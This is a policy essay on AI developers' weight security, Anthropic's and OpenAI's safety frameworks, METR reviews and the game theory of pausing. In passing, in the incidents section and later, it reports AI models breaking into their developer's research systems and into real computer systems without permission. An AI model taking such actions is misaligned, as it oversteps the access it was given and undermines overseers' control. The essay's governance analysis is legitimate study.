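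OpenAI can take competitors into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other developers' safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but this assessment doesn't require it to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's or to announce that it has lowered a standard.

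### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic relies more on explaining its decisions. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping the commitment to pause and separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It also began publishing Risk Reports, which it must do every three to six months.

Under version 3.1 of the policy, from April 2026, a Risk Report covers every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significant further risks. Anthropic must describe the main threats, its models' capabilities, and how it protects those models. For each threat, it must assess the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether it has crossed the relevant capability threshold and, if so, whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry, and explain why the benefits justify the risk.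 Anthropic can therefore fall short of its own recommendation without breaking its policy, provided it reports the shortfall.

The reports assess both Anthropic's marginal risk, meaning its own contribution, and the "absolute" risk. In the first report, Anthropic described absolute risk as the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like its own. A company with careless competitors could have a low marginal risk and a high absolute one. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its marginal risk is small.

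If Anthropic finds the absolute risk high but justifies proceeding partly on the grounds that the marginal risk is low, it must also compare its models and protections with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and set out any benefits of continuing. It must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When the argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

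| | OpenAI's escape clause | Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A competitor has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic argues that it adds relatively little |
| What the company must show | Lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk | How it compares with competitors, and what it has done to press for regulation |
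| Minimum protection | Stronger than the competitor's | None set by the procedure |
| Who approves | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight | The board and the Trust, if the argument plays a major role |
| What the public learns | That OpenAI has lowered its safeguards | The reasoning, with redactions |

Anthropic's procedure has a gap at the start, because the company needs approval from the board and the Trust only if it has already decided that the absolute risk is high. If it rates the risk as low, two executives can authorize it to proceed with weak security.

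### The recommendation of SL4

Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for any developer whose models can automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. Such a developer should be able to argue convincingly that stolen weights would not make anyone, including groups backed by the strongest states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should be able to make the same argument about its own insiders, up to the chief executive.

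Anthropic's own plan for that threshold is different. The company promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers, and to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats. It also promises to study its models' behaviour more systematically and to publish Risk Reports with outside review. It does not promise to reach SL4. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the industry for the lower threshold on biological and chemical weapons, but for this one it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

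Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by April 2026. They may eventually make SL4 cheaper or quicker to reach, but the research won't protect any weights until someone implements its results.

Even SL4 may be too low, because only SL5 is meant to stop the operations that states care about most. Stealing a model that could double the speed of AI research would presumably be one of them.

Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI to progress at twice the baseline rate, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

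On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the share-offering document in which the company discussed it. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had occurred in the past and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the third version, it based its conclusion that it had met the threshold on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

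The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. This is compatible with the later statement, which concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a particular model.

Security takes years to build, so it makes sense to act on a forecast. By the time benchmarks show a faster trend, the models behind it already exist and someone could steal them. But an early finding helps only if the company uses the extra time. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

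### How Anthropic justifies continuing

According to the *Financial Times*, Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that its security was not good enough for its own models. Its policy commits it to keeping protections at least as strong as those it introduced for ASL-3, which do not cover many of the state attackers that SL4 is meant to stop.

That admission came three months before the threshold finding. If Anthropic keeps to the six-month limit in version 3.1, its next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic will have to discuss in that report whether it meets the SL4 recommendation, and on present evidence it would have to say that it doesn't.

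Anthropic is continuing mainly because it considers the risk low. In February, it rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It concluded that its continued work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safer practices workable and informing the world about AI. By August, it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios, but was not slowing development broadly. At these ratings, Anthropic doesn't need the special approval from the board and the Trust.

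The argument from benefits can justify taking some risk but not establish how much, because it would support continuing at almost any level of security. Anthropic has to stay among the leading developers to do the useful things it describes, whether its security is at SL2 or SL4.

Anthropic recommends SL4 at a threshold but judges the risk low without it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes the threshold as an early warning, which could reconcile the two positions, because a company can pass an early warning before its models are dangerous. On that view, though, Anthropic should be using the time in between to reach SL4, and its plan doesn't commit it to doing so.

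One commitment could still force a delay. If Anthropic has developed a model past this threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The November finding may satisfy the first condition, but the second does not seem to hold while OpenAI is building models of similar ability.

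### What METR's reviews add

Anthropic's low ratings would mean more if outsiders with access to the evidence agreed with them. METR has reviewed several, with mixed results.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low" in the February report, and raised significant problems with the rigour of the argument. As of May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

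The August report fared better. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated that one of the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. The uncertainty in any such measurement is far larger than 0.03, so "less than two" accurately described the estimate but misled readers about how close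 it was to the threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, from non-public data. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with most of the increase probably due to AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

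Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But the November finding relies on forecasts, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't discuss.

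The terms of review have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight.

METR's reviews also examine whether AI is speeding up research and whether models might act against their developer's wishes, rather than whether someone could steal the weights. The August report does discuss weight security, but its table of contents lists that discussion under misalignment, among the measures for blocking harmful actions by models. METR's agreement that the risk was low in July is useful evidence about how dangerous the models were, but it does not show that Anthropic could keep a foreign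 intelligence agency from stealing them.

### The case for accepting the risk

A developer could reasonably doubt that anyone will steal its model. Even the strongest intelligence agencies can run only a limited number of top-priority operations, and each one risks exposing methods they want to use elsewhere. A government whose own companies are a few months behind might prefer to wait, or to steal research ideas instead. This argument is weakest for the most capable models, because the abilities that put them over the threshold also make them more rewarding to steal.

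The harm from a theft might also be modest. A model that speeds up AI research is of limited use to a thief without large numbers of chips and skilled staff, and it goes out of date. If Anthropic is progressing at twice the baseline rate, after six months a stolen copy would be a year of ordinary progress behind Anthropic's latest model. But the thief could use the copy to speed up their own research, and Anthropic having a better model wouldn't make the copy less useful for building a weapon or breaking into a power grid.

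While defending Anthropic's new policy, Karnofsky doubted that securing weights should come first, and his doubts support a different argument for proceeding. Security staff are scarce, and weight theft is only one of the threats they have to prevent. An intruder inside a developer's systems could also read its research, use its models without safeguards, or tamper with the training of the next one. Tampering might be worse than theft, because a stolen model gives one more group a dangerous tool, while a hidden change to a widely used model could affect every company and government that relies on it.

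The incidents of 2026 fit this argument. Contractors reached Mythos Preview with a key they should not have had, and OpenAI's own models broke into its research systems. Anthropic had problems with its models too. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pausing higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while the company built better monitoring. Most of that training has resumed. Better control of accounts and closer monitoring would have helped in all of these cases, whereas a cap on outgoing data, the most specialised defence against weight theft, would have done little.

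Known incidents are a biased sample, however. A contractor who misuses a key or a model that breaks into another company tends to leave evidence that somebody reports, while an intelligence agency that copied a set of weights would try to leave none. A developer that sets its priorities by counting past incidents will probably spend too little on defending against the attacks it is least likely to hear about.

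Broad security and weight security also overlap more than Karnofsky suggests. Two-party control, staff vetting and complete records of who did what make it harder to steal weights and to tamper with training. His point is persuasive as advice on what to fix first, especially for a company that hasn't fully reached SL3, but it doesn't establish that the company can safely keep building more dangerous models while it makes those fixes.

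### When the judgement is wrong

A company that proceeds can correct most of its mistakes, but it can't retrieve stolen weights. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report corrected the previous one. Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats with its biological weapons filters switched off, and had published a rating of "very low" at the time. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but if a similar mistake had involved the security of the weights, they might have been stolen before Anthropic disclosed it.

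The estimate of the model's abilities can also go out of date, because a thief can keep using new techniques to improve the stolen copy's performance for years. A developer deciding whether to accept the risk should therefore consider what a thief might be able to do with the model several years from now, which is much harder to estimate than what it can do today.

The people making the estimate have a strong interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the share-offering document as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors that its success depends on the same ability for which it recommends SL4. If its executives concluded that this ability was too dangerous to develop at SL3, they would almost certainly also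 have to conclude that the business plan had to wait.

Mowshowitz also writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That would weaken the Trust as a check on the marginal-risk argument, even where the policy required its approval. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he complains that the August report concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He is a persistent critic of the whole industry, but this pattern is to be expected when a company's staff can write freely about a risk but can't easily stop the work that causes it.

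The November finding is evidence on the other side. Anthropic declared the threshold met before it had observed the acceleration in its current models, though it could have waited. The risk of lawsuits for misleading investors may have encouraged candour. The declaration also had milder consequences than it might once have had. A finding like this could have forced a long pause under the old policy, but under the new one it led to an evaluation of the implications. Removing the penalty seems to have made the company more willing to say that it had met the threshold, but also to have made the statement matter less for security.

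Outside assessment would be most useful for security. Anthropic faulted RAND's assessors for lacking internal access, but Anthropic controls that access. It has already given METR confidential data about the speed of its research, and it could let similarly independent security specialists try to steal the weights.

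## Whether a pause helps if competitors continue

A developer that stops training avoids creating a more dangerous model for thieves to steal, but it can't stop other companies from creating one. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for no longer promising to pause. Version 3.0 of its policy describes a collective action problem, in which everyone's safety depends on choices that no company can make for the others.

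### The case against stopping alone

Suppose the most careful of four leading developers stops training because it can't protect its weights. The other three continue, so dangerous models arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Customers who want the best model switch to a competitor, and investors and some researchers follow. After a year or two, the careful developer can no longer study the most capable models because it doesn't have one, and governments have less reason to ask its advice. Anthropic concluded that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development, and the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. In February 2026 it said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

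The influence at stake is partly influence over other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, which is a reason not to fall behind, but he also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

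That admission weakens the argument, which treats competitors' speed as fixed. If a leader's new models show competitors what is possible and draw money into the industry, competitors might slow down a little when the leader stops. Every company that believes it is more careful than the rest can also make the same argument at the same time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

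How much a company loses depends on how long it stops. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and was still among the leaders in December. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of its Claude model for roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it didn't want to start a race. The race started anyway, and he believes the delay had real commercial consequences, but Anthropic still became one of the leading developers. Delaying a release sets a company back less than stopping research, so Anthropic's example is weak evidence about a pause in training that lasts for years.

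### Whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each of two players does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. If AI companies are in this position, they all want to slow down together, and they need a way to trust one another.

Karnofsky strongly disagrees. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that some companies, which he chose not to name, are not far behind the leaders and would see another company's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

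A competitor that would take advantage of a pause by others might still prefer a pause that everyone joined to a race, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would. If it would rather race, the situation is what game theorists call deadlock. Karnofsky says he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, which suggests that he believes some companies would prefer to race. A more hopeful possibility is an assurance game, in which each player wants to hold back as long as the others do.

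| Game | What the competitor wants | How it responds to a lone pause | What might slow it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | A pause by everyone, above all else | It pauses too, if it trusts the pause to last | Seeing another company pause |
| Prisoner's dilemma | To race alone, but it prefers a pause by everyone to a race by everyone | It keeps racing | An agreement that somebody enforces |
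| Deadlock | To race, even if everyone else would agree to pause | It keeps racing | Compulsion, or a change of mind about the danger |

The companies don't all seem to have the same goals. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry would eventually have to work together on common safety standards and that OpenAI would act by itself until then, as the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026). At about the same time, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that the real danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). Someone who believes that would see a pause by the leaders as a good chance to catch up.

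One company in deadlock can be enough to undo an agreement among the others if it is close to the frontier. If it is two years behind, the others can slow down for a long time before its progress matters.

### What a competitor gains by stealing

A competitor can also catch up by stealing the leader's weights. If a developer hurries to stay ahead of a hostile state but can't keep that state out of its systems, the state may steal the new model and erase the lead. The argument from competition is therefore partly an argument for better security.

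How much a theft would help depends first on how far behind the thief is. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The gap is already small for some purposes, including hacking, at which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model anyone can download, is very capable. In a plan for improving cybersecurity, OpenAI also says it expects advanced hacking ability to spread quickly beyond the leading American companies.

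Suppose a developer nine months behind the leader steals the leader's newest model. The thief has a frontier model immediately, but the leader continues to improve. If the thief learns nothing else from the copy, the theft gives it a one-time gain of nine months, because its own models will have reached the same level by then and the copy will be of little use. A rival three months behind would gain only three months. If the leader pauses, its existing weights therefore become less valuable to a rival, but only because the rival is catching up without them.

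The thief might gain more by training its own models on the copy's answers, or by using the copy to do AI research. Large-scale research needs many chips to run thousands of copies and carry out the experiments they propose. Running one copy takes far fewer. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, just fits into the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which together hold about 1.1 trillion bytes. A criminal group could run such a server, and one copy might be enough to break into a hospital's computers. A state trying to overtake the leader would need far more hardware, so limits on chip exports reduce what it can gain from a theft. Amodei wants the United States to keep those limits while seeking an agreement on AI safety with China.

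Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, the main purposes were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. This appears to be the first time a leading developer has publicly delayed a training run with weight security as a main purpose.

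Whether a six-week delay to improve security helps a company keep its lead depends partly on the length of the lead and how much the delay reduces the chance of theft. If a theft would wipe out a nine-month lead, giving up six weeks (about 1.4 months) of it is worthwhile when doing so lowers the chance of theft by more than about 15 percentage points. The threshold is about 23 points for a six-month lead and 12 points for a 12-month lead.

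These figures are rough. Stolen weights wouldn't give the thief the whole lead, so the reduction would have to be larger. But the delay is also more worthwhile because improved security protects later models and reduces the risk of a thief harming everyone else, which the calculation ignores. The main uncertainty is how much six weeks can achieve. Protection against states takes years to build, and nobody has shown that a few weeks' work would lower a state's chance of success by 15 points.

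### A formal model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the argument from competition mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that harms every team.

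A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are two teams and each knows the other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will prefer to lose as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is therefore *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

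Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, a fifth of the capability it would give up by taking every precaution. If enmity is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 and still win, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win, because the follower would rather lose to a safe competitor than win with a dangerous model.

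Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger, especially when skill matters less than willingness to take risks. They also found that the danger rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns the race is close has a reason to cut its precautions, while a team that doesn't know how close it is has to choose a level of precaution that makes sense on average.

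According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. He argues that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down further. This corresponds to the case in the model where enmity is 1. If the follower were less hostile, or more afraid of a disaster, the leader could give up more than its lead without being overtaken. Amodei's limit therefore depends on his assumption about how badly the other side wants to win.

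The model fits weight theft poorly because it gives each team a fixed capability that competitors can't take. Under that assumption, precautions always reduce the leader's advantage. When theft is possible, some precautions protect that advantage, and a leader that neglects security may lose its lead. Security is therefore more worthwhile than the model implies.

The theoretical race also ends with one winner, whose precautions decide what happens to everyone. In reality, several companies will have dangerous AI models at the same time, and a thief can choose the one with the worst security. A theft also doesn't hurt everyone equally. A government that steals a model may welcome the result, so the leader's weak security gives that government no reason to hold back.

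Finally, the teams in the model choose once, without seeing what the others have chosen, whereas real companies watch one another for years and can change their minds. The model omits the possibility that a pause would persuade a competitor that the danger is greater than it had thought.

### A pause as a warning

When a company says its technology is dangerous, some people will suspect it of advertising. The warning is harder to dismiss if the company gives up revenue and risks its position because of the danger. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have led others to act. They don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is proceeding.

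In reply, Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that a risk is low but can't convince other people that it is high. He expects companies to spend a long time there. A developer that paused as soon as it entered the zone would have little evidence to justify its decision, and he thinks most people would see it as crying wolf. He believed that in the political conditions of February 2026, a lone pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

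Karnofsky also compares the race to a game in which one player offers a draw. The offer is more convincing from the player who is winning, because nobody can suspect that player of trying to escape defeat. If a company loses its lead by pausing, it also loses some of its ability to persuade others to stop. This is a good reason for a company to propose a pause while it is still ahead, but Karnofsky uses it mainly as a reason to stay ahead.

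Karnofsky's point about evidence is persuasive, but the company's private beliefs are evidence too. Outsiders can't inspect its unreleased models or read all its test results. If the people who can are willing to give up money because of what they have seen, a government may reasonably decide to look more closely, even if it isn't yet convinced. That is a more modest effect than persuading the world to stop, and it doesn't require conclusive proof. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but he objects to promising it in advance.

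The warning works only if people believe that the pause is costly. Du Hengfeng (2026) doubts this in *AI巨头放缓先进模型开发“虚与实”*, a comment for the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*. Du accepts that safety is a real concern but thinks money is the deeper motive, because slowing the training of new models immediately saves an enormous amount of computing, and Anthropic could cite safety to explain its slowing growth to investors. By Du's figures, growth in its annualised revenue had dropped from 56% in May to under 20% in July. It is hard to know how much of this to believe without seeing the companies' accounts. But the suspicion alone makes a pause less convincing, and it is strongest just before a company goes public.

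### How others reacted in 2026

OpenAI's slowdown in August gives some idea of how competitors respond, though the company was reacting to its own models' behaviour, not trying to set an example. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers have to slow down and can't overtake. He added that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do this.

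Anthropic did pause some training, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* on 2 September that it was the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause. But it paused because of incidents involving its own models, including one in a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. The two companies had similar technology and similar accidents at about the same time, which explains both pauses without either company having influenced the other. Google and Meta don't appear to have announced pauses in response.

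On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, partly because progress had accelerated drastically since about the summer. Berkowitz reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the call within nine hours. Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer formerly called xAI, was the most surprising supporter because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

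This was very different from the ridicule that Karnofsky had predicted in February for a company that raised the alarm alone. Since then, models from several companies had broken into real computer systems, so people no longer had to rely on a developer's judgement of an ambiguous test. But those incidents involved models acting without permission, not the theft of weights, so a company that paused only because of weak security would probably still be in Karnofsky's grey zone.

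Companies can also support a slower pace without slowing down themselves. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competition. Both companies released stronger models in the following months, and METR's estimate for October showed no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic. Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest sign since then that a company has acted on the idea, but its January date means it has barely begun to affect progress.

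The public reaction may have been larger than the effect on competitors. Hornstein found in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges had made more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington aware of AI's risks, and had worried some of the companies' customers. The increased awareness supports the idea of a pause as a warning, but worrying customers is the commercial damage that makes companies reluctant to pause.

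Berkowitz said there was no similar movement in China. Du expected Google and Meta to continue because they could easily afford to, and expected Chinese developers to keep raising money for new models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need laboratories in different countries to act under the same conditions. It interpreted this view as part of a safety narrative that strengthens Anthropic's market position. If Chinese developers share that interpretation, they won't learn much about the danger from an American pause.

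Du gives a reputational reason for companies to pause together. When a single company slows down, people assume that it can't keep up, but when several do so at once, it looks like a decision by the industry. The first company to pause therefore suffers more damage to its reputation than those that join later, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first.

### Promises that depend on competitors

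In Appendix A of version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic seeks a middle course between promising to pause even if competitors continue and promising nothing. It promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, currently those past the threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic must delay in two situations. In the first, it clearly leads because no competitor is about to build a similarly capable model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then delay until it matches their protections.

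The policy adds a weaker promise about individual safety measures. If a competitor adopts a much better measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's earlier policy started from demanding protections, which an escape clause allowed it to relax if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now Anthropic starts from less demanding protections and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because Anthropic can now proceed in that situation without the demanding protections the old policy would have required.

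In the most likely situation, several companies are close together at the frontier and at least one has weak protections. That meets neither of the two conditions, so neither of Anthropic's promises would require it to delay.

If every company promised to match its competitors, the promises could help preserve strong security where it already existed, but they couldn't create it unless one company went first. Two companies with weak security wouldn't have to improve, because each would be waiting for evidence that the other already had. Karnofsky is more hopeful, and thinks the promises would put significant pressure on all the relevant companies if each approached the matter as Anthropic does, though he describes the promises' main purpose as signalling intentions.

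The promise to delay while in the lead is limited because delaying uses up the lead. A company six months ahead might have to wait up to six months. That would be enough time for changes like those OpenAI made in August, but far too little to build protection against the strongest states.

Both conditions are hard to verify. Anthropic can test a competitor's released products, but not the models the competitor is still training or uses only internally. A competitor would similarly struggle to assess Anthropic's Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know what protections its competitors have, and often what their models can do. He gives this as a reason for not making the promises stronger. If Anthropic had to pause whenever it lacked evidence about a competitor, it might have to make a major sacrifice that nobody believed was useful.

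Security is especially hard to judge from outside, as Anthropic objected when RAND assessed its security. Inspectors who could see inside each company and report only their conclusions would reduce this problem without helping thieves, but they would need access in China as well as the United States.

Reliable verification would also reduce the security that developers need. According to Anthropic's recommendations, developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. They would need protection only against attackers outside the regime. If the strongest states belonged to it, a company might be able to reach the required level of security in months, but a state that secretly broke the agreement would then find the weights easier to steal.

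Neither of Appendix A's conditions seems to have held in November, when Anthropic delayed pretraining. Amodei said the leading American companies were only a few months apart, and no outsider had shown that all of them had strong protections. Anthropic evidently thought a six-week delay was acceptable even without knowing whether its competitors would do the same.

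## Comparing the options with numbers

Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a leading developer will give up some progress for better security. A short calculation helps decide how much it should give up. Nobody knows the right inputs, so the worked example uses invented ones.

Suppose that each week there is a small chance, λ, that someone steals the weights, and that the developer needs T weeks to upgrade its security. The chance that nobody steals them in that time is about exp(−λT), where exp is the exponential function, so the chance of theft is about 1 − exp(−λT). Multiplying this by H, the average harm if someone steals the current model, gives the expected loss. The average includes cases where the thief does nothing terrible with the copy.

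In its August risk report, Anthropic similarly broke down the risk from misaligned models into the probability of a problem, the expected harm if it occurs, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz called this an accounting identity, which is fine "if you could measure these things". The inputs are hard to measure for theft too, but a few conclusions hold over a wide range of them.

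### Six months of exposure

Let the weekly hazard λ be 0.5% and T be 26 weeks. If the developer keeps using its current model as before, the chance of theft is about 12.2%. If it restricts access enough to cut the weekly hazard by four fifths, the chance falls to about 2.6%. Now suppose it could also train a successor whose theft would do three times the harm.

| | Ordinary access | Restricted access |
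|---|---|---|
| Pause training, so only the current model is exposed | 0.122H | 0.026H |
| Train the successor | 0.366H | 0.077H |

A pause reduces the harm a theft would do, and restricting access reduces the chance of a theft. The expected loss is that harm multiplied by that chance, so each measure reduces whatever loss the other leaves. Together they remove about 93% of the expected loss, but each avoids less when the other is already in place. The pause, for example, avoids a loss of 0.244H under ordinary access but only 0.051H under restricted access.

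In this example, restriction alone does better than a pause alone. That ranking depends on how much of the hazard the restriction removes, and hardly at all on λ or H. If the successor is three times as dangerous, restriction must remove about 68% of the hazard to match a pause. Removing 80% may be realistic against criminals, but it is optimistic against an intelligence agency that can recruit staff and wait. If restriction removed only a third of the hazard, training the successor under it would have an expected loss of 0.249H, about twice the loss from pausing with ordinary access. A developer that mainly fears states therefore has a stronger reason to pause than one that mainly fears criminals.

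The table assumes that the successor is dangerous from the first day, which favors the pause. If the successor became dangerous only after 13 weeks, the expected loss from training it would be about 0.24H, and the pause would avoid about half as much loss as the table shows.

Deletion ends all future exposure. It saves 0.122H compared with ordinary access, but only the remaining 0.026H compared with restriction. If retraining would cost $200 million, deletion is better than ordinary access when H is above about $1.6 billion, and better than restriction only when H is above about $7.8 billion. These figures leave out the cost of restricting the model and the value of using it, and that value could easily exceed the cost of retraining.

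### What each week is worth

Restriction lowers the expected loss by 0.096H over 26 weeks, or about 0.0037H a week. On these assumptions, it isn't worthwhile if its drawbacks exceed that amount. For a pause, the limit is 0.0094H a week, or 0.0020H if the developer has already restricted access.

Turning these into money requires a value for H, and surveys offer only a rough guide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The experts most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and the published highlights include no forecast for weight theft. Suppose one theft in 20 led to $100 billion in damage and the rest did none. H would then be $5 billion,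 which would make restriction worth up to $18.5 million a week and a pause by itself worth up to $47 million.

A company that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would pay less than $2 million a week for restriction. This is a numerical example of Nevo's complaint about commercial incentives. The break-even figures therefore describe what society should want a developer to spend, which may be far more than the developer would choose to spend.

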